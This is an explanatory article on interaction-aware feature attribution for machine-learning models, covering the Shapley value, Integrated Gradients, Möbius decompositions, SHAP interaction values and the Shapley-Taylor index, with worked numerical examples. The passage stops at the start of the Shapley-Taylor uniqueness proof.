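# Attribution methods that account for feature and neuron interactions: the Shapley-Taylor index, Integrated Hessians and Archipelago

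## What attribution scores measure, and what one score per feature leaves out

Feature attribution methods explain individual outputs of a machine-learning model. They give each part of an input, called a feature, a score for how much it contributed to the output. Features can be words in a sentence, pixels in an image, columns in a table or sometimes whole documents in a prompt. Developers use the scores to check what a model relies on, for instance whether a sentiment classifier reacts to words that name a religion.

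Most attribution methods are first-order, meaning they score each feature separately and don't score combinations. Separate scores don't show effects that come from features together, such as the praise in "not bad", which neither word expresses alone. Methods that also score pairs and larger sets go back to game theory from the 1970s to 1990s. Three well-known versions for neural networks, the Shapley-Taylor index, Integrated Hessians and Archipelago, date from 2019 and 2020. All three use tools and standards from first-order attribution, especially from the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients.

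### Models, baselines and masks

Attribution methods treat a model as a function $f$ that takes $n$ features and returns a single number. A classifier returns one number per class, so the analyst picks a class and explains its score. A language model returns text, which must first be converted to a number. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) does this by measuring how probable the model's original answer remains when parts of the prompt are missing.

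A feature's contribution only makes sense relative to an alternative. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, compare attribution to blame, since someone who blames a cause has in mind how things would have gone without it. In attribution, the alternative is the baseline, written $x'$. This is a reference input that stands for "feature absent", such as a black image, or a zero vector in place of the numbers that encode a word. Other common baselines are the average of each feature over the training data and random draws from that data. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey these options and conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

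Masking means replacing chosen features with their baseline values. Let $S$ be the set of features that are not masked, and $F(S)$ the model's output when all the others are at baseline. This turns the model into a function of which features are present, with $2^n$ possible inputs for $n$ features. The sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" has six words, so it has 64 masked versions. In Kang and colleagues' example, masking the word "never" flips the sentence's sentiment score from positive to negative. The context of a pair or set of features is the setting of all the other features, each either present or masked.

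A sentence with masked features is unlike the text the model was trained on. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, warn that the model may behave erratically on such input, which would make the explanation unfaithful. One remedy is to replace the masked features with plausible values, drawn either independently of the remaining features or conditionally on them. Independent draws can still produce odd combinations, while conditional draws change what is being measured, because the replacement values retain whatever the remaining features predict about the masked ones. Every score below therefore depends on both the model and the baseline.

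### The Shapley value and Integrated Gradients

Lloyd Shapley proposed his value in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. For attribution, the features are the players and $F(S)$ is what a group of them earns. Start with everything masked, unmask the features one at a time in random order, and note how much the output changes at each step. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

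$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[F(S\cup\{i\}) - F(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all features, and the binomial coefficient counts the sets of a given size, so each size carries the same total weight.

*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2024) illustrates this with a three-player game. Players 1, 2 and 3 earn 1, 2 and 4 alone. Players 1 and 2 together earn 3, players 1 and 3 earn 5, players 2 and 3 earn 7, and all three earn 8. Player 1 adds exactly 1 to any group, so its Shapley value is 1. Player 2 adds 2 when player 3 is absent and 3 when player 3 is present. Player 3 comes before player 2 in half of all orderings, so player 2's Shapley value is the average, 2.5. By the same reasoning, player 3's Shapley value is 4.5.

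The three values sum to 8, the total the group earned. In general, the scores add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, a property called completeness (or efficiency in game theory). The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies completeness and three other axioms, and Gevaert and Saeys give the proof. The other axioms require that a player who always adds the same amount receives that amount, that relabelling the players changes nothing, and that the values of a weighted sum of games are the same weighted sum of the separate values. The popular explanation tool SHAP relies on this result. It comes from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which treats an explanation as itself a simple additive model with one effect per feature.

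Integrated Gradients uses derivatives instead of masks. The obvious approach would be to take the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each feature changes, at the input itself. Sundararajan and colleagues show how this fails with a network of one variable, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. Between the baseline 0 and the input 2 the output climbs from 0 to 1. But it stops climbing at $x=1$, so the gradient at the input is zero, and the only feature there is would get no credit. Their remedy is to move along the straight line from baseline to input and add up the gradient on the way:

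$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

Integrated gradients also satisfies completeness, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. Economists already knew the method as Aumann-Shapley cost sharing, the continuous counterpart of the Shapley value. It takes much less computation than an exact Shapley value, which needs the model's output for every subset of features. Sundararajan and colleagues report that it takes 20 to 300 gradient evaluations.

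### Two models with the same scores

One model of two features outputs their product $x_1x_2$, and another outputs their average $(x_1+x_2)/2$. Both outputs rise from 0 to 1 between the baseline $(0,0)$ and the input $(1,1)$.

For the product, the first feature added contributes 0 and the second contributes 1. Each feature is second in half of the orders, so the Shapley values are $(1/2, 1/2)$. Along the straight line, both features equal $\alpha$, so the gradient with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2 = \alpha$, which integrates to 1/2 from 0 to 1. For the average, each feature contributes 1/2 in either order, and the gradient with respect to each feature is 1/2 everywhere. Both methods therefore return $(1/2, 1/2)$ for both models.

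However, masking one feature lowers the product to 0 but the average only to 1/2. Someone who takes "feature 1 contributed a half" to mean that removing feature 1 lowers the output by a half would be right about the average but wrong about the product, and couldn't tell from the scores which case applies.

The discrete derivative tells the two apart. For a pair $i, j$ in a context $T$ that contains neither of them, it is

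$$\delta_{ij}F(T) = F(T\cup\{i,j\}) - F(T\cup\{i\}) - F(T\cup\{j\}) + F(T)$$

This quantity is the effect of adding $i$ when $j$ is present, minus the effect of adding $i$ when $j$ is absent. It is zero when the two features do not interact in that context. For the product it is $1-0-0+0=1$, and for the average it is $1-\tfrac12-\tfrac12+0=0$. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020) build their method on this quantity in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*.

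*How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) pictures the four outputs as points above the corners of a rectangle. The discrete derivative is zero exactly when one flat plane passes through all four points. The paper's definition of an interaction generalises this picture to any number of features. A set of features interacts in $f$ when $f$ cannot be written as a sum of functions that each leave out one member of the set. A main effect is what a single feature does without interacting with others, and a higher-order interaction involves three or more features.

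This definition concerns the function over its whole domain, whereas an attribution compares one input with one baseline, so it can miss an interaction that the definition counts. Tsang and colleagues give $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ as a function with an interaction. With baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, its values at the four corners are 0, 1, 1 and 2, so the discrete derivative is zero. With the same baseline and input $(1,-1)$, the output is 1 when only $x_1$ is present and 0 at the other three corners, so the discrete derivative is $-1$. Two features with an interaction score of zero at one input may therefore still interact at another.

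### Möbius coefficients: a function taken apart

With three or more features, a pair can interact in one context and not in another. A fuller account assigns every set of features its own pure contribution, after removing the contributions of all its subsets. This is the set's Möbius coefficient:

$$a(S) = \sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}F(T), \qquad F(S) = \sum_{T\subseteq S}a(T)$$

Game theorists call the same quantity the Harsanyi dividend (*The Weighted Möbius Score*, 2023). The easiest way to calculate it by hand is to work up from small sets. The table shows this calculation for two models. Model A is the game from Gevaert and Saeys, and model B is identical except that it outputs 11 instead of 8 when all three features are present.

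| Features present | Output of A | Coefficient in A | Output of B | Coefficient in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1, 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 1, 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 2, 3 | 7 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 8 | 0 | 11 | 3 |

The coefficient for features 2 and 3 is $7-2-4=1$. The coefficient for all three features in model B is 11 minus the single features' coefficients, $1+2+4$, and the pair's coefficient, 1, which leaves 3. With each feature equal to 1 when present and 0 when masked, model A is $x_1+2x_2+4x_3+x_2x_3$, and model B has an extra term $3x_1x_2x_3$. In model B, the discrete derivative of features 2 and 3 therefore depends on feature 1. It is 1 when feature 1 is masked and $11-3-5+1=4$ when feature 1 is present, because the triple's coefficient of 3 is then added to the pair's 1.

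The coefficients also show what happens to interactions in a first-order score. John Harsanyi observed in 1963 that the Shapley value splits every coefficient equally among the members of its set:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\ni i}\frac{a(S)}{|S|}$$

As with the product, a pure interaction appears only once its last member is added, and each member is equally likely to be last, so the members share it equally. In model B, feature 1 gets its own 1 plus a third of the three-way interaction's 3, for a total of 2. Feature 2 gets $2+\tfrac12+1=3.5$ and feature 3 gets $4+\tfrac12+1=5.5$. The model $2x_1+3.5x_2+5.5x_3$ has no interactions but gets the same three scores.

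First-order scores do include interactions, as completeness guarantees, but each feature's score combines its main effect with its shares of every interaction that involves it, and these parts can't be recovered from the total. *TT-FSI* (2026), a paper on fast interaction scores, describes interactions as invisible to standard SHAP analysis, which is fair in the sense that a reader can't see them in the scores. Jumelet and Zuidema describe the problem better when they write that interactions "are lumped together".

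Integrated Gradients combines main effects and interactions by a different rule. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, extend the Möbius decomposition to features that vary continuously. Here a pure interaction of a set is a function that depends on exactly the features in the set and is zero whenever any of them is at its baseline. With a baseline of zero, for example, $a + bx_1^2 + c\sin x_2 + dx_1x_2^2$ splits into the constant $a$, the main effects $bx_1^2$ and $c\sin x_2$, and the pure interaction $dx_1x_2^2$. They prove that every function has such a decomposition and that, under a few modest axioms, it is unique.

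They also show that Integrated Gradients divides a product of powers among the features in proportion to their exponents. For $dx_1x_2^2$, it gives feature 1 a third and feature 2 two thirds, whereas the Shapley value gives each a half. The two methods agree on $x_1x_2$ only because its exponents are equal. Their more extreme example is $x_1^{100}x_2$ at the input $(2,2)$, where Integrated Gradients attributes 100/101 of the output to $x_1$.

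Neither Integrated Gradients nor the Shapley value is clearly correct. For $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at the input $(1,3)$, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while the Shapley value gives half to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented Integrated Gradients, call a preference between these answers "somewhat subjective". That seems reasonable, since the output being divided depends on both features together.

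There are $2^n$ coefficients, more than a million for 20 features, which is too many to read. Interaction methods therefore either score only sets of features up to a fixed size, called the order of explanation, or search for the few sets that matter.

### Synergy and redundancy

A third two-feature example, alongside the product and the average, is $x_1+x_2-x_1x_2$, which behaves like a logical OR because it equals 1 when either feature is 1. Its Shapley values at $(1,1)$ are 1/2 each, since whichever feature is added first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing. Integrated Gradients gives each feature the integral of $1-\alpha$ from 0 to 1, which is also 1/2.

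| Model | Output with both | Output with either one alone | Scores from both methods | Discrete derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product (AND) | 1 | 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | −1 |

The product model shows synergy because the two features have an effect together that neither has alone. In the OR model the features are redundant, so once one is present, the other adds nothing.

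Both are common in language. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) compares two sentiment models on the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a pre-trained language model, classified it as positive with 98.2% confidence, and "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction even though "bad" is a negative word. A smaller convolutional network, trained from scratch, classified it as negative with 97.6% confidence, and its main interactions were negative ones, such as that between "movie" and "bad". The interactions help explain why DistilBERT got the sentence right. First-order scores can mislead on such phrases. Kang and colleagues report that, in the sentence about the actress, these scores give positive sentiment to "never" and to "fails", although only the double negative is positive.

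Repeated adjectives are the standard example of redundancy. Tsang and colleagues use the phrase "bad terrible awful horrible movie", in which any one of the four adjectives would be enough to make the phrase negative. In a made-up example, "bad" and "awful" each lower a sentiment score by 2 alone, and together they lower it by 3. The discrete derivative is $-3+2+2=+1$. The interaction is positive even though both words are negative, because the second word lowers the score by less than it would alone.

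The interaction in "not bad" is also positive. If "not" alone lowers the score by 0.5, "bad" alone lowers it by 2 and the pair raises it by 1, the discrete derivative is $1+0.5+2=3.5$. This positive value comes from a reversal of meaning, whereas the earlier one came from repetition, so readers need the main effects to interpret an interaction score.

Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, found the same ambiguity in tabular models. An OR function with both inputs on and an AND function with one input off yield the same Shapley interaction value, although the inputs substitute for each other in the OR function and the input that is off blocks the other in the AND function. Oh's method compares a feature's effect by itself, its effect in context, and the effect of all the remaining features, then assigns a label such as "amplified", "redundant" or "gated". In Oh's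 test, interaction values alone never separated substitution from blocking, while the labels identified each about three times in four. *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) addresses the problem by giving each pair of features two scores. An interaction index measures synergy, and a redundancy score is high when at least one feature provides strong evidence alone and the two together provide little more than the stronger one.

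Oh compared pairs of features with nearly identical SHAP values on eight real tabular datasets. In 45 to 57% of the pairs, the two features received different labels, meaning that they played different roles despite their similar first-order scores. The exact share depends on a user-set threshold for what counts as a relevant effect. On synthetic data, where Oh knew the true logic, the labels matched it in 95% of cases, so noisy labelling is unlikely to explain the result.

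### Neurons instead of inputs

The players don't have to be inputs. All the formulas above also work for neurons if $F(S)$ is the model's output when only the neurons in $S$ keep their activations and the rest take a reference value such as zero. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) extends integrated gradients to internal neurons. *Do ResNets Route?* (2026) switches whole residual branches on and off, the blocks whose outputs a network adds to a running total. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) measures interactions between features that an auxiliary network has extracted from a model's activations. One score per neuron leaves out interactions, just as one score per word does. This omission matters at least as much for neurons, since they can gate one another or serve as backups. If two neurons form an OR, switching off either one alone changes nothing,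 so an experimenter who tests neurons one at a time would conclude that the network needs neither.

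## Before 2019: interaction scores from statistics, game theory and early neural network research

Statisticians studied interactions long before researchers tried to explain neural networks. Their main tool was the factorial experiment, which tries every combination of the factors under study. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (Tsang, Enouen and Liu, 2021) traces it to John Lawes and Joseph Gilbert's 1843 crop trials at Rothamsted, an English agricultural station.

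Suppose a plot yields 2 tonnes untreated, 3 with nitrogen, 3 with phosphate and 6 with both. The interaction is $6-3-3+2=2$ tonnes, which is the discrete derivative from the previous section. Someone who varies one factor at a time never grows the plot with both treatments, so they can't calculate the interaction. Ronald Fisher stressed this point in 1926. His two-way analysis of variance (ANOVA), published in 1925, detects interactions between two factors from differences among group averages. In 1949 John Tukey added a test of whether two factors combine additively.

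These tests take one combination of factors at a time. The number of combinations grows exponentially with their size, and running many tests produces false positives. The lasso avoids separate tests by fitting one model with many interaction terms and shrinking the unimportant ones to zero, but the analyst has to write down the terms in advance. Additive Groves (2008) allows interactions of any form. It trains one tree-based model that can use the interaction and another that can't, then compares their accuracy, which is slow. For continuous features, Friedman and Popescu (2008) replaced the four-way difference with a derivative. Features $i$ and $j$ interact if

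$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{\partial^2 f(x)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\right]^2>0$$

Nearly all of this work aimed to find interactions in a dataset, often by analyzing a model trained on it. Explaining a single model output is a different task, because two words can interact in one review but not in another, and a model may miss an interaction in its data or learn one that isn't there.

### Interaction in game theory

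Game theorists had a more suitable starting point, a function of which players are present. Owen (1972), in *Multilinear Extensions of Games*, extended this function from the corners of a cube, where each player is either in or out, to the whole cube. The multilinear extension is linear in each variable and agrees with the game at the corners. In terms of Möbius coefficients it is

$$\tilde F(x)=\sum_{S\subseteq N}a(S)\prod_{i\in S}x_i$$

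The extension's value at $x$ is the average output when each feature $i$ is present with probability $x_i$, independently of the others. For model B from the previous section, it is $x_1+2x_2+4x_3+x_2x_3+3x_1x_2x_3$, where each variable can now take any value from 0 to 1.

The extension's derivative with respect to $x_2$ is $2+x_3+3x_1x_3$. Setting every variable to $t$ and integrating from 0 to 1 gives $2+\tfrac12+1=3.5$, which is feature 2's Shapley value. Integrated Gradients would therefore return the Shapley value if applied to the multilinear extension. Owen (1975), in *Multilinear extensions and the Banzhaf value*, showed that the derivative at the cube's midpoint gives the Banzhaf value, an alternative score that weights every context equally. Feature 2's Banzhaf value is 3.25.

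Differentiating again, with respect to $x_3$, leaves $1+3x_1$. This runs from 1 to 4, the two discrete derivatives of features 2 and 3 in model B, and its average along the diagonal is 2.5. That average is the Shapley interaction index of the pair. Murofushi and Soneda had proposed such an index for pairs, and in 1999 Grabisch and Roubens, in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, gave an axiomatic basis for sets of any size. The general formula is

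$$I(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus S}\frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-|S|)!}{(n-|S|+1)!}\;\delta_SF(T),\qquad \delta_SF(T)=\sum_{W\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|W|}F(T\cup W)$$

Dhamdhere and colleagues explain the weights with a random ordering. They merge the members of $S$ into one player, shuffle the players, and take the discrete derivative of $S$ given the players that come before it. The index is the average of this derivative over all orderings. In model B, feature 1 comes before the merged pair half the time, so the index is the average of 1 and 4.

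Three of the axioms are linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom, under which a player who always adds the same amount interacts with nobody. For a pair, the recursive axiom requires the index to equal the Shapley value of $i$ when $j$ always takes part, minus the Shapley value of $i$ when $j$ never does. In model B, feature 2 has a Shapley value of 4.5 when feature 3 is always present and 2 when feature 3 is always absent, so the index is again 2.5. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Technical Note*, also write the index as the value of the merged pair minus the value of each member without the other, which here is $8.5-2-4=2.5$.

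The index lacks completeness, meaning that its scores do not sum to the model's output. For single features it equals the Shapley value, and the three Shapley values in model B already sum to the full output of 11. The pairs add 1.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and the triple adds 3, for a total of 19.5. The scores can still show whether two players help each other, but they cannot divide up a prediction, because a score of 2.5 does not correspond to 2.5 units of the output. The Shapley-Taylor index of 2019 gives up the recursive axiom to get completeness.

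### SHAP interaction values for trees

Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, found a way to make the index add up. They worked with tree ensembles, models that sum the outputs of many decision trees. Their SHAP interaction values split each pair's index into two equal halves, $\Phi_{ij}=\Phi_{ji}=I(\{i,j\})/2$, and define the main effect as whatever remains of the Shapley value:

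$$\Phi_{ii}=\phi_i-\sum_{j\neq i}\Phi_{ij}$$

For model B this gives the following matrix, with main effects on the diagonal.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Feature 2 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Feature 3 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 3.5 |

Each row sums to a Shapley value and the whole matrix sums to 11. The features contribute 1, 2 and 4 on their own, but each diagonal entry is 0.5 lower. This is because the pair entries include more than the full three-way interaction, and the main effects are reduced to offset the excess. Without interactions among three or more features, the diagonal would equal the features' individual contributions.

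The recursive axiom also makes the values quick to compute. Lundberg and colleagues already had an algorithm, Tree SHAP, that calculates exact Shapley values for trees. When a feature is absent, the algorithm follows both branches of any split on it and averages their outputs, weighted by how many training examples went each way. To get interactions, they run it twice for each feature $j$, once with $j$ fixed as present and once with $j$ fixed as absent, and compare the results. The running time grows as $TMLD^2$ for $T$ trees, $M$ features, and at most $L$ leaves and depth $D$ per tree. A direct calculation takes time that grows as $2^M$.

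The time saved is large even compared with sampling. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) estimates that, for a kidney-disease model with 333 features, methods that only query the model would have needed almost two days of processor time to compute ordinary Shapley values and over three years to compute interaction values.

The same paper demonstrates the use of interaction values on a model of mortality risk, in which a systolic blood pressure of 180 raised the logarithm of the predicted hazard by 0.2 to 0.6, depending on the person. According to the interaction values, most of this spread was due to age, with high blood pressure adding more risk when it started early in life. A later algorithm, from *Beyond TreeSHAP* (2024), computes Shapley interactions of any order for trees.

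### Second derivatives and first-layer weights

Neural networks lack the branching structure that makes Tree SHAP fast, but they have derivatives. The Hessian is the table of second derivatives of the output with respect to every pair of inputs. For a term $\beta_{12}x_1x_2$, the entry for $x_1$ and $x_2$ is $\beta_{12}$ everywhere. For most other functions, the entry changes with the input values, so it measures interaction at a single point.

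*Learning Global Pairwise Interactions with Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cui, Marttinen and Kaski, 2019) gives each pair one score for a whole dataset, with an estimate of uncertainty. It uses networks that have a probability distribution over their weights, and averages the Hessian over the data. A plain average can miss interactions. For example, the mixed derivative of $x_1^2x_2$ is $2x_1$, which can average to zero if $x_1$ is negative as often as positive. Averaging absolute values avoids this, but also adds up noise for pairs that don't interact. As a compromise, the method clusters the data, averages within each cluster, and then takes absolute values.

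A more basic problem is that the Hessian at the input can be zero even when two features interact strongly. Janizek and colleagues illustrate this with a network trained to compute XOR, which is high when exactly one of two features is on. With both features on, the discrete derivative is $0-1-1+0=-2$, a strong interaction, but the network is flat around all four possible inputs, so the Hessian is zero at each. The plain gradient fails in the same way on $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$.

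The problem is even worse for ReLU networks, which are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, however strongly the features interact. Integrated Hessians later avoided this by replacing ReLU with a smooth function. Janizek and colleagues also object that the method of Cui and colleagues requires a Bayesian neural network. Only the uncertainty estimates seem to require one, since Janizek and colleagues themselves compute the Hessian on an ordinary network for comparison.

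Neural Interaction Detection avoids derivatives and reads the network's weights. Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, start from the fact that a network's final step only adds up its last hidden units. Two features can therefore interact only if their paths meet at some unit before the output. The method looks for these meetings in the first hidden layer. For a set of features $S$ at unit $i$, the strength is

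$$\omega_i(S)=z_i\,\min_{j\in S}|W_{ij}|$$

Here $W_{ij}$ is the weight from feature $j$ to unit $i$, and $z_i$ measures the unit's influence on the output, found by multiplying the absolute values of all the later weight matrices. If a unit has influence 3 and weights of 2, 0.5 and 0 on three features, the interaction between the first two has strength 1.5, and any interaction that includes the third has strength 0. The minimum makes sense because a feature with a small weight can't contribute much to an interaction at that unit. It also worked best of the six kinds of average tested.

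To find larger sets, the algorithm takes the two features with the largest weights at each unit, then the top three, and so on. It then adds up each set's strengths across units. Each unit yields at most $p-1$ candidate sets for $p$ features, instead of nearly $2^p$.

On ten artificial functions with known interactions, the method ranked pairs with an average AUC of 0.92, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. Additive Groves scored 0.87 and ANOVA 0.72. The method ran orders of magnitude faster than Additive Groves. But the ranking depends on how the network is built. Adding a small separate network for each feature's main effect raised the AUC on one function from 0.85 to 0.996 and lowered it on another from 0.98 to 0.70.

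The method works well for finding interactions in data, but it doesn't help explain a single prediction because the weights are the same for every input. It also needs a plain feedforward network, which rules out convolutional networks and transformers.

### Scores for single sentences and DNA sequences

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) designed contextual decomposition, in *Beyond Word Importance*, to explain single predictions of LSTMs, networks that read a sentence one word at a time and update a running memory. An LSTM's gates control this memory by multiplying one signal by another, which lets words affect each other.

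The method picks a phrase and splits every internal state into a part $\beta$ that comes from the phrase alone and a part $\gamma$ that involves any other word. Ignoring constant terms, if a gate is $a_\beta+a_\gamma$ and the signal it multiplies is $b_\beta+b_\gamma$, then

$$(a_\beta+a_\gamma)(b_\beta+b_\gamma)=a_\beta b_\beta+(a_\beta b_\gamma+a_\gamma b_\beta+a_\gamma b_\gamma)$$

The first product goes to the phrase and the rest goes to $\gamma$. Gates also contain curved functions such as tanh, which don't split into sums by themselves. For those, the method averages over the orders in which the terms could be added:

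$$L(y_1)=\tfrac12\big[\tanh(y_1)-\tanh(0)\big]+\tfrac12\big[\tanh(y_1+y_2)-\tanh(y_2)\big]$$

This is a Shapley value for a two-player game. The $\beta$ part at the end of the sentence gives the phrase's score. The interaction in "not bad" is the phrase's score minus the scores of "not" and "bad".

Murdoch and colleagues tested contextual decomposition on movie reviews in which people had labelled the sentiment of every phrase. They picked reviews containing a long phrase whose sentiment opposed that of the whole review, and measured how well each method's scores separated positive phrases from negative ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Contextual decomposition reached 0.74, the plain gradient 0.61 and Integrated Gradients 0.33. The interaction scores from contextual decomposition also separated negations that make a phrase positive from those that make it negative.

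However, the labels record how people read the phrases, so agreement with them is mostly evidence that the scores are plausible. A positive phrase could have an unusual effect inside a particular LSTM, and a faithful score would then disagree with the label. The division of credit between a phrase and its interactions with other words is also partly a matter of convention, and *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) points out that this division is itself a source of error.

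The bigger practical limit is that each type of layer needs its own splitting rule. *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* (2018) extended the method to convolutional networks and used its interaction scores to gradually build up groups of words or pixels. The extension needed separate rules for convolution, max-pooling, dropout and ReLU, according to *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022). In 2020 Janizek and colleagues saw no straightforward way to handle the self-attention layers of transformers. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) has since provided rules for them.

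Deep Feature Interaction Maps need no such rules, because they put an existing attribution method to a new use. Greenside, Shimko and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering epistatic feature interactions from neural network models of regulatory DNA sequences*, score every letter of a DNA sequence, change one letter, and score the sequence again. If the score of another letter changes, the two interact:

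$$\text{interaction of } j \text{ with } i = C_j(\text{original})-C_j(\text{letter } i \text{ changed})$$

Here $C_j$ is the first-order score of letter $j$. If $C_j$ were the effect of removing $j$, this expression would be the discrete derivative in the context of the full sequence. One backward pass through the network scores all the letters at once, so the computation for a given set of changes grows with the number of letters instead of the number of pairs. However, the scores are approximate and can be asymmetric, with $i$ affecting $j$ by a different amount than $j$ affects $i$.

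In a test on artificial DNA, Greenside and colleagues trained a network to recognise sequences that contained two particular short patterns together. It classified new sequences perfectly. Among pairs of the four planted patterns, only the pair that defined the class received strong interaction scores.

This method suits DNA because each letter has only three alternatives. A blood pressure reading or a pixel has many possible replacements, so the result would depend on which one the analyst chose.

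### What was missing in 2019

SHAP interaction values came closest to what people explaining neural networks needed. They describe single predictions and sum to the output, but the only practical algorithm for computing them exactly was for tree models. The Shapley interaction index applies to any model, but its scores don't sum to the output and take exponential time to compute exactly. The methods built for neural networks took less computation, but their scores didn't sum to the output either, and most of them worked only for certain architectures or kinds of input. No interaction score for single predictions yet combined the three properties of applying to any model, summing to the output and being practical to compute.

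## 2019: the Shapley-Taylor index, which divides a prediction among sets of features

The Shapley-Taylor index applies to any model, and its scores always sum to the output. Dhamdhere and colleagues at Google released it in 2019 and published it at a machine-learning conference in 2020. The analyst picks an order of explanation $k$, and the index scores every set of up to $k$ features. At $k=1$ the scores are ordinary Shapley values, and at $k=2$ the index gives each feature a main effect and each pair an interaction score.

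The choice of $k$ affects both the number of scores and their values. In the Shapley interaction index, by contrast, a pair's score does not depend on which other sets the analyst looks at.

### Scores from random orderings

As with the Shapley value, the features start out masked and the analyst unmasks them one at a time in a random order $\pi$. For a set $S$, let $\pi^S$ be the features that come before every member of $S$. The score of $S$ in that ordering is

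$$I^k_{S,\pi}=\begin{cases}\delta_SF(\emptyset) & \text{if } |S|<k\\[2pt] \delta_SF(\pi^S) & \text{if } |S|=k\end{cases}$$

and the index is the average over all orderings. Here $\delta_S$ is the discrete derivative for a set of any size. Sets smaller than $k$ get their discrete derivative with everything else masked, so the ordering makes no difference to them. Only sets of exactly $k$ features have a score that averages over contexts.

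Model B from the earlier sections, $x_1+2x_2+4x_3+x_2x_3+3x_1x_2x_3$, shows how this works at order 2. The main effects are 1, 2 and 4, the amounts each feature adds alone. The discrete derivative for features 2 and 3 is 1 when feature 1 is masked and 4 when it is present. Feature 1 comes before both of them in a third of all orderings, so the pair's score is $\tfrac23\cdot1+\tfrac13\cdot4=2$. Each of the other two pairs has a derivative of 0 without the third feature and 3 with it, so each scores 1. The main effects and pair scores sum to the model's output, $7+2+1+1=11$.

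The Shapley interaction index gave features 2 and 3 a score of 2.5 because feature 1 comes before them half the time when they are merged into one player, but before both only a third of the time when they are separate.

Counting the orderings gives a closed form for sets of size $k$:

$$I^k_S=\frac{k}{n}\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus S}\binom{n-1}{|T|}^{-1}\delta_SF(T)$$

For features 2 and 3 this is $\tfrac23\left(1+\tfrac42\right)=2$, as before. The sum covers every subset of the remaining features, so the exact index needs exponentially many model calls. Sampling orderings gives an approximation whose scores still sum to the output, because the scores from each ordering do.

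Researchers are still looking for faster ways to compute the index exactly. In *Interaction Tensor SHAP*, Hasegawa and Okada (2025) rewrite the index in terms of tensors and conclude that the difficulty of computing it depends on how the model is represented, not on the index itself. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) gives a formula for computing the index on decision trees that stand in for the original model.

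### Why four axioms are not enough

Dhamdhere and colleagues keep linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom from the Shapley interaction index. Here the dummy axiom means that if a feature always adds the same amount, its main effect is that amount and every larger set containing it gets zero. The fourth axiom, completeness, replaces the recursive axiom.

The Shapley value is the only index for single features that satisfies these four axioms, but many indices for pairs satisfy them. Dhamdhere and colleagues explain why with a family of simple models. For a set $T$ of $t$ features, let $u_T$ output 1 when all the members of $T$ are present and 0 otherwise. Game theorists call this a unanimity function, and it is a pure interaction of $T$. Every model is a weighted sum of such functions, with the Möbius coefficients as weights. By linearity, the scores for each $u_T$ therefore determine the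 scores for every model.

At order 2, the dummy axiom gives zero to anything that includes a feature outside $T$. Symmetry gives every member of $T$ the same score $\alpha$ and every pair in $T$ the same score $\beta$. Completeness then requires

$$t\alpha+\binom t2\beta=1$$

which is one equation with two unknowns. For the product $x_1x_2$ it becomes $2\alpha+\beta=1$. One solution gives the whole output to the pair. Another gives a quarter to each feature and a half to the pair, and this is what comes from applying the Shapley value twice, first to the model and then to the resulting scores. Dhamdhere and colleagues mention this alternative in passing, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn later developed it under the name Recursive Shapley. It reports main effects for two features that do nothing alone.

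The fifth axiom, interaction distribution, sets $\alpha$ to zero. In general, it requires a pure interaction of $T$ to contribute nothing to any proper subset of $T$ with fewer than $k$ members. At order 2, this keeps interactions out of the main effects.

### The uniqueness proof

With the fifth axiom in place, only one set of scores is possible for $u_T$:

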